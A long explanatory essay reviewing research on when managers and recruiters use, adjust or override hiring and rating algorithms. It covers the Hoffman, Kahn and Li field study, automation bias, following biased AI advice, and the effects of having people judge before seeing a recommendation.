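In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people were almost as likely to use an algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts by 2 percentiles as when they could adjust them by 10. They had no preference about how well a student had done, so a small change was enough to make the forecast partly theirs. A manager who has to tell an employee that their work is below average gains little from raising the score slightly, because the score would still be below average and the conversation just as unpleasant.

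If this is right, the size of the permitted change should matter much more for ratings than it did for test scores. Managers would probably be happy to use an algorithm they could adjust without limit, since they could turn any low rating into a high one. But the algorithm would no longer correct inflated ratings. Lin and colleagues did not compare limits of different sizes, so this is a guess.

Lin and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on motivated reasoning, the tendency to examine unwelcome conclusions more critically than welcome ones. A manager who gets an unwelcome rating asks what data the algorithm used and whether it can assess this particular employee accurately. Changing the score doesn't answer these questions. When managers change the weights and watch the result move, they feel that they understand the calculation and that it resembles their own reasoning, so they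 trust it more. In the experiment, greater use of the algorithm was associated with this feeling of understanding, but not with the time managers spent trying out the weights or with a general sense of autonomy.

That fits the second Groningen study, in which people felt far more in control but were hardly more willing to use the procedure. The managers reported their own understanding, though, and people may say they understand a tool because they have decided to trust it.

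Another, less flattering explanation is that changing the weights can raise a low rating. In a hypothetical case, an algorithm scores three parts of customer feedback from 1 to 5 and combines them with weights of 50%, 20% and 30%.

| | Speed | Courtesy | Problem-solving | Rating with weights 50/20/30 | Rating with weights 20/50/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Colleague | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.3 | 2.7 |

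If the manager decides that courtesy matters more than speed, the employee rises from below the middle of the scale to above it. If the manager were rating a whole team, the same change would lower the colleague's rating by the same amount. But each manager in the experiment rated only one employee, so changing the weights can have the same effect as changing the score. The 63% is the share of managers who used the algorithm and does not measure how low the employee's final rating was. An employer could prevent this by having managers set the weights for the whole team before anyone sees a rating.

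### Employees who trusted the algorithm they did not understand

A field experiment provides evidence against the theory that understanding leads to trust. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, studied employees who decide how many of each product to send to a fashion company's stores. Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade.

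For half of the decisions, employees got a recommendation from a simple algorithm, a weighted average of sales in the previous three weeks. For the other half, it came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays, and was hard to understand. Both algorithms' recommendations often differed from what the employees would have done. Employees accepted the machine-learning model's recommendations more often and made better decisions with it. Where the two algorithms were about equally good, overruling the simple one led to more empty shelves and lower revenue.

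DeStefano and colleagues then held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made these decisions. They found a pattern they call overconfident troubleshooting. When the simple algorithm recommended something surprising, employees looked into how it had reached the number, made up an explanation for the mistake they thought they saw, and overruled it. Employees could not do this with the opaque model. Knowing that respected colleagues had helped develop and test that model also reassured them when they were unsure.

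The two algorithms therefore differed in more than how easy they were to understand. Employees knew that peers had worked on the opaque model, and Brown reports that this, combined with the model's opacity, led them to accept it. The simple algorithm also left out promotions and holidays, so an employee who knew a holiday was coming had a sensible reason to depart from it, even if such departures did harm overall. The study can't separate these causes, but it measured real decisions that affected sales, whereas Lin and colleagues asked managers about an invented employee.

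Both studies found that people who felt they understood an algorithm were more confident, but this confidence led the managers to follow it and the fashion employees to overrule it. One possible reason is that the managers had set the weights themselves. Someone who has chosen how much courtesy counts has little reason to object to its weight, while someone who only sees another person's weights may disagree with them.

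Whether people want a particular result may also matter. The fashion employees had no reason to want a particular number of handbags in a store, and they overruled the simple algorithm because they thought they knew better. The managers did want a particular result, so taking part in the calculation may have left them with fewer excuses to reject one they disliked. If so, showing managers the formula without letting them take part in the calculation could backfire by giving them excuses.

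There is limited evidence on explanations alone. FM magazine's *Mitigating algorithm aversion for internal investment decisions* suggests that explaining algorithms to employees could help, especially for decisions about people, such as hiring. But explanations made no clear difference in the experiments by Dargnies and colleagues and by Bohlen and colleagues.

Peer involvement suggests a compromise that none of these studies tested directly. A firm could let a few respected managers choose the weights and then apply those weights to everyone. Most managers would not have chosen the weights, but they would know that people like them had. In the Groningen study, participants' own weights were less accurate than published ones but far more accurate than holistic prediction, so the loss of accuracy need not be large.

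### Overriding to look skilled

Managers can also have a reputational reason to override an algorithm, apart from any feelings about the employee or applicant. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) presents a mathematical model of workers who can report either the algorithm's prediction or their own. Skilled workers sometimes know something the algorithm doesn't, so they are sometimes right to override it. Unskilled workers would predict best by always following it. But if they did, overriding the algorithm would show that a worker was skilled, so unskilled workers would be tempted to override it too.

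As a simplified example, suppose half of a firm's managers are skilled and override the algorithm in 30% of cases. If the unskilled managers never override, colleagues can be certain that a manager who does is skilled. If the unskilled override in 10% of cases, 75% of overrides come from skilled managers. If they also override in 30% of cases, an override is no evidence of skill. Unskilled managers will therefore override some of the time, as long as the gain in reputation outweighs the harm from being wrong more often. In the model, this happens even though everyone is rational and knows that the algorithm is better than an unskilled worker.

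The model also predicts more overriding when the algorithm is less certain. Following an uncertain prediction is less valuable, so an unskilled worker loses little by overriding it. Skilled workers also override uncertain predictions more often, which makes an override a better sign of skill. The paper cites a 2023 finding that radiologists were less likely to follow an algorithm when they thought its forecast was more uncertain.

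Predictions about job performance are very uncertain. At a validity of .36, about 38% of the people the Groningen formula predicts to be above average will turn out below it, so the model predicts many overrides in hiring. The forecasters worked anonymously online and had no colleagues to impress, which may be one reason they were content with changes as small as 2 percentiles. A manager who wants to look like a good judge of people has to reject the algorithm's choice openly, and may do so most readily when the formula's top candidate is only slightly ahead.

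## Do managers' overrides improve decisions?

Managers who override a formula to look skilled or spare an employee's feelings may also know something the formula leaves out. For example, a recruiter may know that people with long commutes rarely last on the night shift. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, a study of a car-parts retailer, says most firms let managers override data-driven tools because of this kind of private knowledge.

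The opposing argument is that managers use the same freedom to act on hunches and favour people they like. Kuncel and colleagues thought that experts' errors outweigh their insights, but they compared formulas with experts' own predictions. A manager who sees the formula's recommendation and only occasionally overrides it could do better than those experts. Most of the laboratory experiments can't show whether managers' overrides improve decisions, because participants knew nothing that the model didn't.

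### Fifteen firms and a test with three colours

The best evidence from real hiring comes from *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018), which studied 15 firms filling low-skill service jobs similar to data entry, test grading and call-centre work. The firms had all bought the same job test from one supplier, an online questionnaire about applicants' skills, personality and how they would handle various situations at work. The supplier had matched such answers with workers' later performance, and an algorithm used those correlations to rate each applicant green (high potential), yellow (moderate) or red (low). About 48% of applicants were green, 32% yellow and 20% red.

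The firms encouraged their managers to consider the colours but let them hire whomever they preferred. These managers were recruiters, who generally did not supervise the people they hired. The later version of the paper covers nearly 266,000 hires, but two thirds of them were made before the firms introduced the test, so the evidence on overrides comes from the other 91,000, which 445 managers made from 400,000 applicants.

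Hoffman and colleagues judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. The median stay was only 99 days, and the firms paid for training that could last several weeks, so early departures were expensive. Hires rated green stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who stayed 18 days longer than those rated red.

The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare workers hired with and without it. With the test, workers stayed about 25% longer, and the share who stayed a year rose by 7.5 percentage points. Managers could override the test throughout, so the comparison shows that a test with a right to override was better than no test, but not whether the overrides helped.

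### Counting overrides

To count overrides, Hoffman and colleagues grouped applicants into pools of everyone a manager was considering at one location in one month, about 260 people on average. When a manager hired a yellow applicant, the researchers counted one exception for each green applicant in the pool who was not hired. When a manager hired a red applicant, they counted one for each green or yellow applicant who was not hired.

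A raw count of exceptions would make managers with large applicant pools look more inclined to override. Hoffman and colleagues therefore divided the count by the largest number of exceptions possible in each pool, which a manager would reach by hiring the reds first, then the yellows. For example, a manager with four vacancies and a pool of ten greens, six yellows and four reds would reach the maximum by hiring all four reds.

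| Whom the manager hires | Exceptions | Exception rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 greens | 0 | 0% |
| 3 greens, 1 yellow | 1 × 7 = 7 | 11% |
| 3 greens, 1 red | 1 × (7 + 6) = 13 | 20% |
| 4 reds | 4 × (10 + 6) = 64 | 100% |

Managers overrode the test routinely, at an average rate of 22% across the firms' pools. The rate varied a good deal between managers, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points.

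### Knowledge or bias?

A high exception rate could mean that a manager knows a lot or that the manager has poor judgment. To separate the two, Hoffman and colleagues built a model in which a manager values each applicant at

(1 − *k*) × performance + *k* × something else

The "something else" is unrelated to performance. It could be a shared hobby or an honest mistake, such as too much faith in a good interview. A manager with a *k* of 0 cares only about performance, and one with a *k* of 1 ignores it. Managers also get a private signal of each applicant's performance, which is more precise for some managers than for others.

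In this model, managers make more exceptions if they have better signals, which improve the quality of their hires, or a higher *k*, which lowers it. So if managers who make more exceptions hire worse workers, better information alone cannot explain the exceptions, and bias or error must be part of the explanation.

Managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations hired workers who left sooner. Hoffman and colleagues compared managers at the same location with similar applicant pools and found that an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with job stays 6% shorter, or about six days on a median stay of 99. Locations that made more exceptions also gained less from the test. The test lengthened stays by about 26% at a location with an average exception rate. Their estimates imply a gain of about 9% at a location one standard deviation above that average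 and about 45% at a location one standard deviation below it.

Managers may still have useful knowledge, since a biased manager can also be well informed. The result also doesn't show that a firm should forbid overrides, because Hoffman and colleagues compared managers who overrode more with managers who overrode less, and no firm in their data forced managers to follow the test. They mention a cap on exceptions as a possible middle course. In *The Hiring Revolution*, an interview published by Analysis Group, Hoffman said that overrides "may not always add value" and that the pattern varied among managers.

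### Could the overrides be better than they look?

The firms' records show who started work, but not who got an offer. If every green applicant turns down the job and the manager then hires a yellow applicant, the hire looks like an override. Hoffman and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, which account for 84% of hires, and the result held.

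A manager may also hire a yellow because that month's greens are weak. Hoffman and colleagues could partly check this because managers sometimes passed over a green and then hired them in a later month. These greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows chosen over them, but the estimate is noisy, and Carrier Management had reported 8% based on the paper's first draft. The result is clearer for reds. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14% longer than the red, and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 12% longer.

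The evidence against hiring applicants rated red is much stronger than the evidence against hiring those rated yellow. Even this comparison may make the test look slightly better than it is, because managers chose which passed-over applicants to hire later and probably chose the better ones.

Tenure is also a questionable measure of a good hire. A slow worker with no other options may stay for years, and a manager could sensibly accept shorter stays in return for faster work. Hoffman and colleagues had data on output per hour for 62,427 workers at six of the firms. Managers with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who completed 0.11 fewer tasks an hour, against an average of 8.4. The difference could be chance, but the margin of error rules out all but a tiny gain from overriding, so these managers were not trading tenure for speed.

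Workers the test rated green, yellow or red worked at about the same speed, and output did not clearly rise when the firms introduced the test. Overriding the test therefore did no detectable harm to speed, perhaps because following it did little to raise speed. The case against overrides depends on how much a firm cares about turnover, and these firms did care about it.

Hoffman and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to skilled or more complex jobs, where a manager's impressions may be more useful. They cite research that found managers' discretion over performance management valuable in a highly skilled service profession. Recruiters who never work with the people they hire also have little chance to notice their mistakes. Managers hiring for their own teams would have more chance to learn, and might better judge who will fit in.

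### Choosing software engineers

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, tested a model that a large company had trained on past applications to predict which software engineering candidates would pass its interviews. In a field experiment, the model overrode the company's experienced résumé screeners in randomly chosen cases.

Candidates whom the algorithm picked and the screeners would have rejected were 14% more likely to pass the interview and get an offer than candidates whom both had picked, and 18% more likely to accept it. Those who joined were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. These candidates were also less conventional, and more often came from less prestigious colleges or lacked a referral.

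Cowgill then used the screeners' and the algorithm's assessments together to predict interview results, and nearly all the weight went to the algorithm's. He found no group of candidates for whom the human judgment was better. Screeners who learned the algorithm's assessment deferred to it.

This experiment is strong evidence against overrides at the résumé stage, even for skilled jobs. But the screeners and the algorithm judged the same résumés, so the screeners had little chance to know something the algorithm didn't. Interviewers can learn more by meeting a candidate, and they still decided who got an offer.

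In *Small Numbers Bargaining in the Age of Big Data*, Barach, Kaul and colleagues (2019) studied an online labour platform that recommended applicants to employers. Firms relied heavily on the recommendations when choosing which applicants to view, but ignored them when choosing whom to hire from among those they had interviewed. Experienced employers and those with specialised jobs relied less on the recommendations. Barach and colleagues argue that a platform can find generally acceptable workers, while a firm is the better judge of who suits it in particular. However, firms that were merely overconfident about their interviews would behave in the same way.

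### Recruiters who corrected an algorithm

The results were more favourable to human discretion in a recent Danish study, which measured gender balance instead of performance. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, a trained model compared the job advertisement with the CVs in the portal's database and recommended 100 candidates. Recruiters did not have to look at the list, and they skipped it for 37% of vacancies. They could then search the database themselves before contacting candidates.

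Kaya and Bogers compared a woman's chance of being chosen with a man's. A ratio of 1 means equal chances, and .80 means a woman's chance was 80% of a man's.

| How Jobindex found the candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Algorithm's top candidates, with no recruiter involved | .70 |
| Recruiter skipped the list and searched | .81 |
| Recruiter looked at the list, then searched | .85 |
| – candidates the recruiter took from the list | .79 |
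| – candidates the recruiter found by searching afterwards | .88 |

The recruiters made the algorithm's list more balanced when they chose from it, and more balanced still when they added their own candidates. They may have been correcting a flaw in the tool. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the algorithm had learned biases from a time when recruiters could still see candidates' names and photos. The portal now hides these, which leaves less room for favouritism.

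However, recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to look at the list, often based on how difficult the job seemed, so the vacancies in the second and third rows may differ in other ways. Jobindex also doesn't know whom the employers hired. The ratios therefore don't show whether recruiters contacted better candidates than the algorithm would have. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, which reviews some of the older field studies, likewise concludes that those studies don't show that less human discretion is always better.

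### Overrides that employees can see

Hiring studies treat an override as a prediction that turns out right or wrong, but in a company's reward system, an override may also change how people work. *Incentive Effects of Subjective Allocations of Rewards and Penalties* (2022) examines a company that ranked employees on objective measures, then let managers depart from the ranking when they gave out rewards and penalties. Everyone could see the rankings and the final decisions, so employees knew when a manager had departed from the ranking.

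Employees who were treated better than their ranking had led them to expect later improved, and those who were treated worse declined. These changes were in addition to the effect of the reward or penalty itself. A generous override may therefore have a benefit that measures of accuracy would miss. But the managers may also have favoured people they already expected to improve, in which case they were using private knowledge well and the override did not cause the changes. When the number of rewards is fixed, moving one employee up the list also moves another down, and the second employee can see it.

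### Zara's clearance sales

Managers can also override a tool because their goal differs from the one it was built for. The fashion retailer Zara developed software that recommended price cuts for clearance sales, and a 2008 pilot raised sales revenue by almost 6%. When Zara introduced the software more widely in 2010, its managers often ignored the recommendations. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, analysed seven sales campaigns and found that managers still followed an old rule of thumb of clearing stock quickly. The longer a product would take to sell out, the more likely they were to depart from the recommended price. Managers who overrode more of the recommendations earned less revenue, according to *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023), a summary by IESE, the business school where Sáez de Tejada Cuenca works.

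Zara let managers keep overriding its price recommendations but changed what they saw on the screen. Showing them the revenue they were earning made no clear difference. When Zara added a revenue benchmark, managers of franchise stores followed the recommendations 9.5 percentage points more often, up from 46.4%. A recruiter whose boss asks every week how many vacancies are still open has a similar reason to ignore a test designed to reduce turnover. Hiring differs from pricing clothes, though, because candidates can decline an offer and employers usually wait longer to see results than Zara, which learned within weeks how a price had worked.

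### When people and AI work together

The pattern in these studies is common in other fields. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

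The result depended heavily on whether the AI or people were more accurate. When the AI was more accurate, letting a person decide with its help was 0.54 standard deviations worse than using the AI alone. When people were more accurate, the combination beat both by 0.46. In one experiment, the AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and the combination with 69%. On photographs of birds, the AI scored 73%, people 81%, and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

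If that is right, free overrides are poorly suited to predicting job performance, because formulas usually predict it better than people do. Vaccaro and colleagues did not study hiring specifically, though, and their results varied a great deal between experiments.

Their update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers generative AI and shares almost no studies with the first. It pools 1,955 results from 420 papers and finds that people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, so the problem persists with newer AI. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual entries may contain mistakes.

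In the update, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. That fits having software screen résumés and people conduct interviews, but the comparison is between different experiments, so it can't prove that dividing the work caused the gain.

### When does a right to override pay?

Comparing a human-AI combination with the AI alone makes sense only if the employer could let the AI decide. If some managers ignore a fixed formula, a less accurate formula that more people use may be better, as it was in the forecasting experiments. A calculation shows how many more people would have to use it for this to be true in hiring.

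Let *p* be the share of managers who use a fixed formula and *q* the share who use one they can adjust. Everyone else judges holistically. Write *F* for the validity of the fixed formula, *A* for that of the adjusted formula and *H* for that of holistic judgment. The average validity across all managers is

with a fixed formula: *pF* + (1 − *p*)*H* = *H* + *p*(*F* − *H*)

with an adjustable formula: *qA* + (1 − *q*)*H* = *H* + *q*(*A* − *H*)

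The adjustable formula has the higher average if *q*(*A* − *H*) is greater than *p*(*F* − *H*), or, as long as adjusted predictions are better than holistic ones, if

*q* / *p* > (*F* − *H*) / (*A* − *H*)

In the Groningen experiment with the airline's ticket agents, validity was .36 for the fixed formula, .28 for the freely adjusted one and .16 for holistic judgment. The threshold is then .20 / .12, or 1.67, so the right to override has to raise the number of users by at least two thirds. The forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues provide two possible values for this increase.

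| Share using the formula: fixed → adjustable | Ratio | Average validity, fixed | Average validity, adjustable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% → 76% | 2.4 | .22 | .25 |
| 47% → 70% | 1.5 | .25 | .24 |

The right to override produces a net gain in the first case and falls just short of one in the second. The figures are only illustrative, because the validities come from predicting ticket agents' performance and the shares from forecasting students' test scores. The calculation also assumes that managers who accept the formula only because they can override it adjust it as sensibly as everyone else, but they may be the most eager to change it.

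Some conclusions don't depend much on the exact numbers. With these validities, an employer whose managers already use the fixed formula more than 60% of the time can't gain from allowing free overrides, because uptake would have to rise more than 1.67-fold, to over 100%. If managers are about equally willing to use either version, as they were in the Groningen experiment, the fixed formula is better.

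A tight limit on adjustment would lower the threshold. If it kept the validity of the adjusted formula at .34, the threshold would be .20 / .18, or 1.11. An increase in use from 47% to 70% would easily exceed it, raising average validity from .25 to .29. The forecasters accepted tight limits almost as readily as loose ones, but managers who have to deliver a bad rating may not.

When managers chose the weights in the Groningen experiment, validity was .31, so use would have to rise by a factor of 1.33 for the employer to break even. In the share-price experiment by Gubaydullina and colleagues, control over one weight raised use from 44% to 58%, a factor of 1.32. With an increase of that size, the employer would almost exactly break even.

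These conclusions would change if managers had relevant information that the formula lacks. If their adjustments raised validity above .36, the threshold would fall below 1, and the right to override would be worthwhile even if it didn't increase adoption. Hoffman and colleagues point out that many firms already have the data to check for this in their own hiring: who applied, what the test recommended, whom each manager hired and how long those people stayed.

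## Does a manager who can override stay attentive?

A right to override improves decisions only if the manager looks at the case, sees that the recommendation is wrong and is willing to override it. In the Zurich forecasting experiment, however, people corrected the model's large errors no more often than its small ones.

Researchers who study automation distinguish commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, from omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the software didn't flag it. A recruiter who interviews a weak candidate because of a high score makes a commission error. Failing to notice that the software misread a career break is an omission error.

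### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether a more accurate tool makes recruiters less careful. He paid 181 freelance recruiters their usual rates, about $40 an hour on average, to decide which of 44 applicants for a software engineering job should get an interview. They were told to judge only mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an international survey of adults that included a maths test, so he knew which applicants were good enough. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

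One group of recruiters worked without AI. The others had a tool that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or practically always, and were told in their instructions which it was. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback after each one. The results cover the remaining 32 and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| Tool | Recruiters followed it | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
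|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 72% | 20 |
| Right about 75% of the time | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| Right about 85% of the time | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Practically always right | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 85% tool spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75% tool, and their decisions were no more accurate. Dell'Acqua explains this with a model in which reading an application carefully takes effort. Suppose careful reading always reveals the right answer, but the recruiter will only do it to avoid a risk of error greater than 10%. If the tool is right 85% of the time, following it blindly carries a 15% risk, so the recruiter reads carefully and gets every decision right. If the tool is right 95% of the time, the risk is only 5%, so the recruiter stops reading and gets 95% right, which is worse than with the less accurate tool.

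The experiment supports the claim about effort better than the claim about accuracy. The difference between 75% and 74% could easily be chance (p = .5). When Dell'Acqua also counted how confident the recruiters were in each decision, the group with the weaker tool did better, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. The two groups opened about the same number of sections in each application, so the only evidence of a difference in effort is the time they spent.

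The table also seems at odds with the idea that the recruiters had stopped paying attention. Those with the 85% tool would have been about ten points more accurate if they had always followed it. They overruled it in about 26 of every 100 cases. Judging by the averages, roughly 8 of these overrides corrected a mistake and 18 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Even recruiters who knew that their tool was almost never wrong overruled it 15% of the time. The same calculation for the 75% tool implies that recruiters caught nearly all of its mistakes and replaced about as many right answers with wrong ones. Catching that many mistakes seems too good for people who were right 72% of the time unaided, so these splits are rough.

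Buying worse software because of this experiment would therefore be a mistake. Dell'Acqua suggests designing tools that keep people engaged, rather than just less accurate ones. His model also assumes that a careful reader is always right. He notes that if effort only makes a correct answer more likely, a good enough tool beats a poor one, although performance may still dip at levels of quality in between.

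The weaker tool raised accuracy by about 3 points among recruiters who described themselves as experienced, and hardly at all among the others. The perfect tool raised it by 11 points among the experienced recruiters and 17 among the rest, because experienced recruiters were less willing to accept its recommendations without changing them.

### Distrusting the software and following it anyway

Asking managers whether they trust a tool does not reveal how much it influences them. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022), in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, gave 694 French professionals involved in hiring a job advertisement for an HR manager and two invented résumés, one clearly better suited to the job. Some participants saw no recommendation. Others saw a recommendation for either the stronger or the weaker résumé, from the head of a recruitment agency or from an invented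 start-up's algorithm.

Participants said they trusted the human expert more than the algorithm, by about 0.4 points on a nine-point scale, even when the recommendation was wrong. But wrong advice from the algorithm affected their choices more. Without advice, 36% of participants ranked the weaker résumé first, compared with 40% of those given wrong advice by the expert and 55% of those given wrong advice by the algorithm.

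Compared with no advice, correct advice from the algorithm widened the gap between the ratings of the two résumés by less than 0.1 points on a ten-point scale, while wrong advice moved it about 0.7 points the other way, putting the weaker résumé slightly ahead. A tool with this effect would lower the quality of decisions even if it were right more often than not.

Among people who got wrong advice from the algorithm, more experienced recruiters were more likely to follow it. So were those who rated their own judgment above the algorithm's, which was the strongest predictor. Conscientious people were less likely to follow it. These patterns come from one exploratory analysis and need to be replicated, but they suggest that a manager's confidence in outdoing the software is a poor safeguard.

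Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux don't think they have proved automation bias. More than a third of participants preferred the weaker résumé without any prompting, so the task was harder than it looked. Participants may also have thought the software had spotted something they had missed. That is reasonable for someone who is seeing a tool for the first time and has no record of its results, but a manager who has used one for a year has seen more of its mistakes.

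### Biased advice

Employers often present human review as a protection against discrimination by software, so it matters whether reviewers notice when recommendations disadvantage a group. In the University of Washington study *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened comparable résumés for 16 occupations with a simulated AI. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI or when the AI had no racial preference. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Some people's choices shifted even though they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant.

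The participants in that study had no existing preference for the AI's bias to reinforce. *Selective adherence* is the tendency to follow algorithmic advice when it matches a bias one already holds. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) traces the idea to Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who found that people were more likely to follow an algorithm's negative verdict about someone from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. A biased reviewer would then let through the errors that most need correcting.

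Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach tested this in hiring by asking 260 German speakers, most with no HR experience, to help choose a manager and a software developer. For each job, participants saw the photos, names and qualifications of eight applicants, along with scores from 0 to 100 that participants could change with a slider. In the biased version, applicants with Turkish names scored 10 points lower than equally qualified Germans and never reached the final selection.

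Afterwards, 41% of those who had seen the biased scores said the algorithm favoured Germans. But 12% of those who had seen fair scores said the same, so fewer than 41% probably noticed the bias.

Participants corrected some of the bias. They changed biased scores more than fair ones, and generally in the right direction. Judging by the published averages, their changes removed about 4 of the 10 points that separated the Turkish applicants from equivalent German applicants. Participants who changed the scores more were no more likely to report a bias. They may have adjusted individual scores that looked wrong without seeing that all of them were wrong in the same way. A reviewer who works like this can make each decision a little fairer without ever telling the employer that the software needs fixing.

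The experiment offers only weak support for selective adherence. Of six correlations between participants' attitudes to Turkish people and how much they changed the scores, only one was significant, and it was small (.16). People with more negative feelings were somewhat less likely to report a bias, but these feelings explained only 5% of the variation. The analysis also seems to include the half of participants whose scores contained no bias to follow or notice. In personnel decisions, the clearest evidence that people follow the advice that suits them is still that managers rated leniently, using an algorithm less when it gave their employee a low score.

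Software can also make people harsher. In *Fired by an algorithm?*, Bartosiak and Modlinski (2022) had 76 final-year HR students choose a punishment for each of five employees, on a scale of 0 (none), 1 (verbal counselling), 2 (written warning), 3 (suspension with an improvement plan) and 4 (dismissal). For 45 of the students, an app described as having learned from more than 1,000 real cases first recommended a punishment. The researchers had written the recommendations and made most of them stricter than the punishments six HR experts had chosen.

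| Case | Experts | App | Students alone | Students with app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes late, first time | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 20 minutes late, second time in three months | 1 | 3 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Stole $150, confirmed | 4 | 4 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Racist behaviour, confirmed | 3 | 4 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Sexual harassment, accused but not confirmed | 3 | 4 | 0.3 | 3.0 |

Students with the app were harsher in all five cases and finished sooner, in 104 seconds on average compared with 133 for students without it. In the last case, students without the app would have done almost nothing until the facts were known, while those with it chose, on average, to suspend the employee.

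It is less clear whether the app made the decisions worse. It moved the students' decisions closer to the experts' in the theft and harassment cases and further away in the other three. The benchmark is the opinion of six people, and some readers will think the students were right about an unproven accusation without the app. The sample is also small, and the researchers dropped 30 of the original 106 participants, including everyone who finished in under 40 seconds. Excluding the fast finishers was reasonable for a study of considered judgments, but it removed the people most likely to have clicked through without reading.

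### Why a careful manager may still comply

Making managers pay attention may not be enough, because a manager who has read everything and believes the recommendation is wrong may still follow it. A mistake made against the software's advice is more embarrassing than the same mistake made with it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this mathematically in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. Their examples are a judge who fears the consequences of releasing someone the software recommended jailing and a doctor who skips a recommended test, but the model carries over easily to hiring.

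Let *m* be the cost of rejecting someone who would have done well and *b* the cost of hiring someone who fails. An employer does best if the manager hires whenever the probability of failure is no higher than

*m* / (*m* + *b*)

Now suppose the software recommends rejection, and the manager will suffer an extra personal cost *e* if they hire the candidate anyway and the candidate fails. There might be an audit, or an awkward meeting in which someone asks why they ignored the system. The manager will then hire only if the probability of failure is no higher than

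*m* / (*m* + *b* + *e*)

If all three costs are equal, the threshold falls from 50% to 33%. Suppose the manager believes a candidate has a 40% chance of failing. With *m* and *b* both set at 1, hiring this person costs the employer 0.4 on average and rejecting them costs 0.6, so the employer would want to hire. For the manager, the third cost raises the average cost of hiring to 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so the manager rejects the candidate. The manager's knowledge is wasted even though the manager was attentive.

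McLaughlin and Spiess show that the larger the extra penalty for a mistake made by departing from a recommendation, the more closely people follow the recommendation and the worse the result for the employer. If the penalty is large enough, people depart from the advice only when they are certain. In some settings, giving any recommendation then leads to worse decisions than giving none. The penalty could also be psychological, since people tend to feel losses more strongly than gains and can come to measure losses from the recommendation.

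The model can include a similar penalty for rejecting someone the software recommended. In hiring, this penalty is probably smaller, because nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have done. If so, the pressure falls mainly on managers who want to hire someone the software rejected, which is the override applicants would most want.

This is a theory, and McLaughlin and Spiess don't measure how large the extra penalty is for managers. It is also in tension with the reputational model discussed earlier, in which people override an algorithm to look skilled. Both could be true in the same firm, since a manager may enjoy being seen to pick an unusual candidate and also dread having to explain one who failed. Which feeling is stronger probably depends on whether colleagues remember the successes or the failures.

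### Judging before seeing the advice

An obvious remedy is to have managers record their own judgment before they see the software's. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this with mock criminal cases in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three defendants and rated each one's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. They also saw ratings from an invented AI system, and its rating of the last defendant contradicted the witness statements. Half gave their own rating before seeing the AI's, and the other half saw the AI's rating first and then confirmed or changed it.

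Judging before seeing the AI's advice clearly protected people's own opinions. In the case where the advice was wrong, 66% of those who had not yet seen it gave the right verdict, compared with 37% of those who had. But after the first group saw the AI's assessment and had to confirm or change it, only 43% of their decisions were right, compared with 34% in the other group, a difference that could be chance.

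A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, was similarly disappointing. In the three cases where the AI's advice was wrong, participants who had judged first gave more accurate opinions of their own, but only 31% of them made the right final decision in all three, compared with 30% of the others.

The form's design may have affected the results. Participants who had judged first then started from the AI's verdict and decided whether to change it, as officials do with many real systems, instead of deciding whether to revise their own. Agudo and colleagues also cite a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen on decisions about defendants awaiting trial, in which people who gave a judgment both before and after seeing the algorithm's were the most accurate. Agudo and colleagues propose going further by having a person make the decision, the software give a second opinion, and someone else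 look at the cases where the two disagree.

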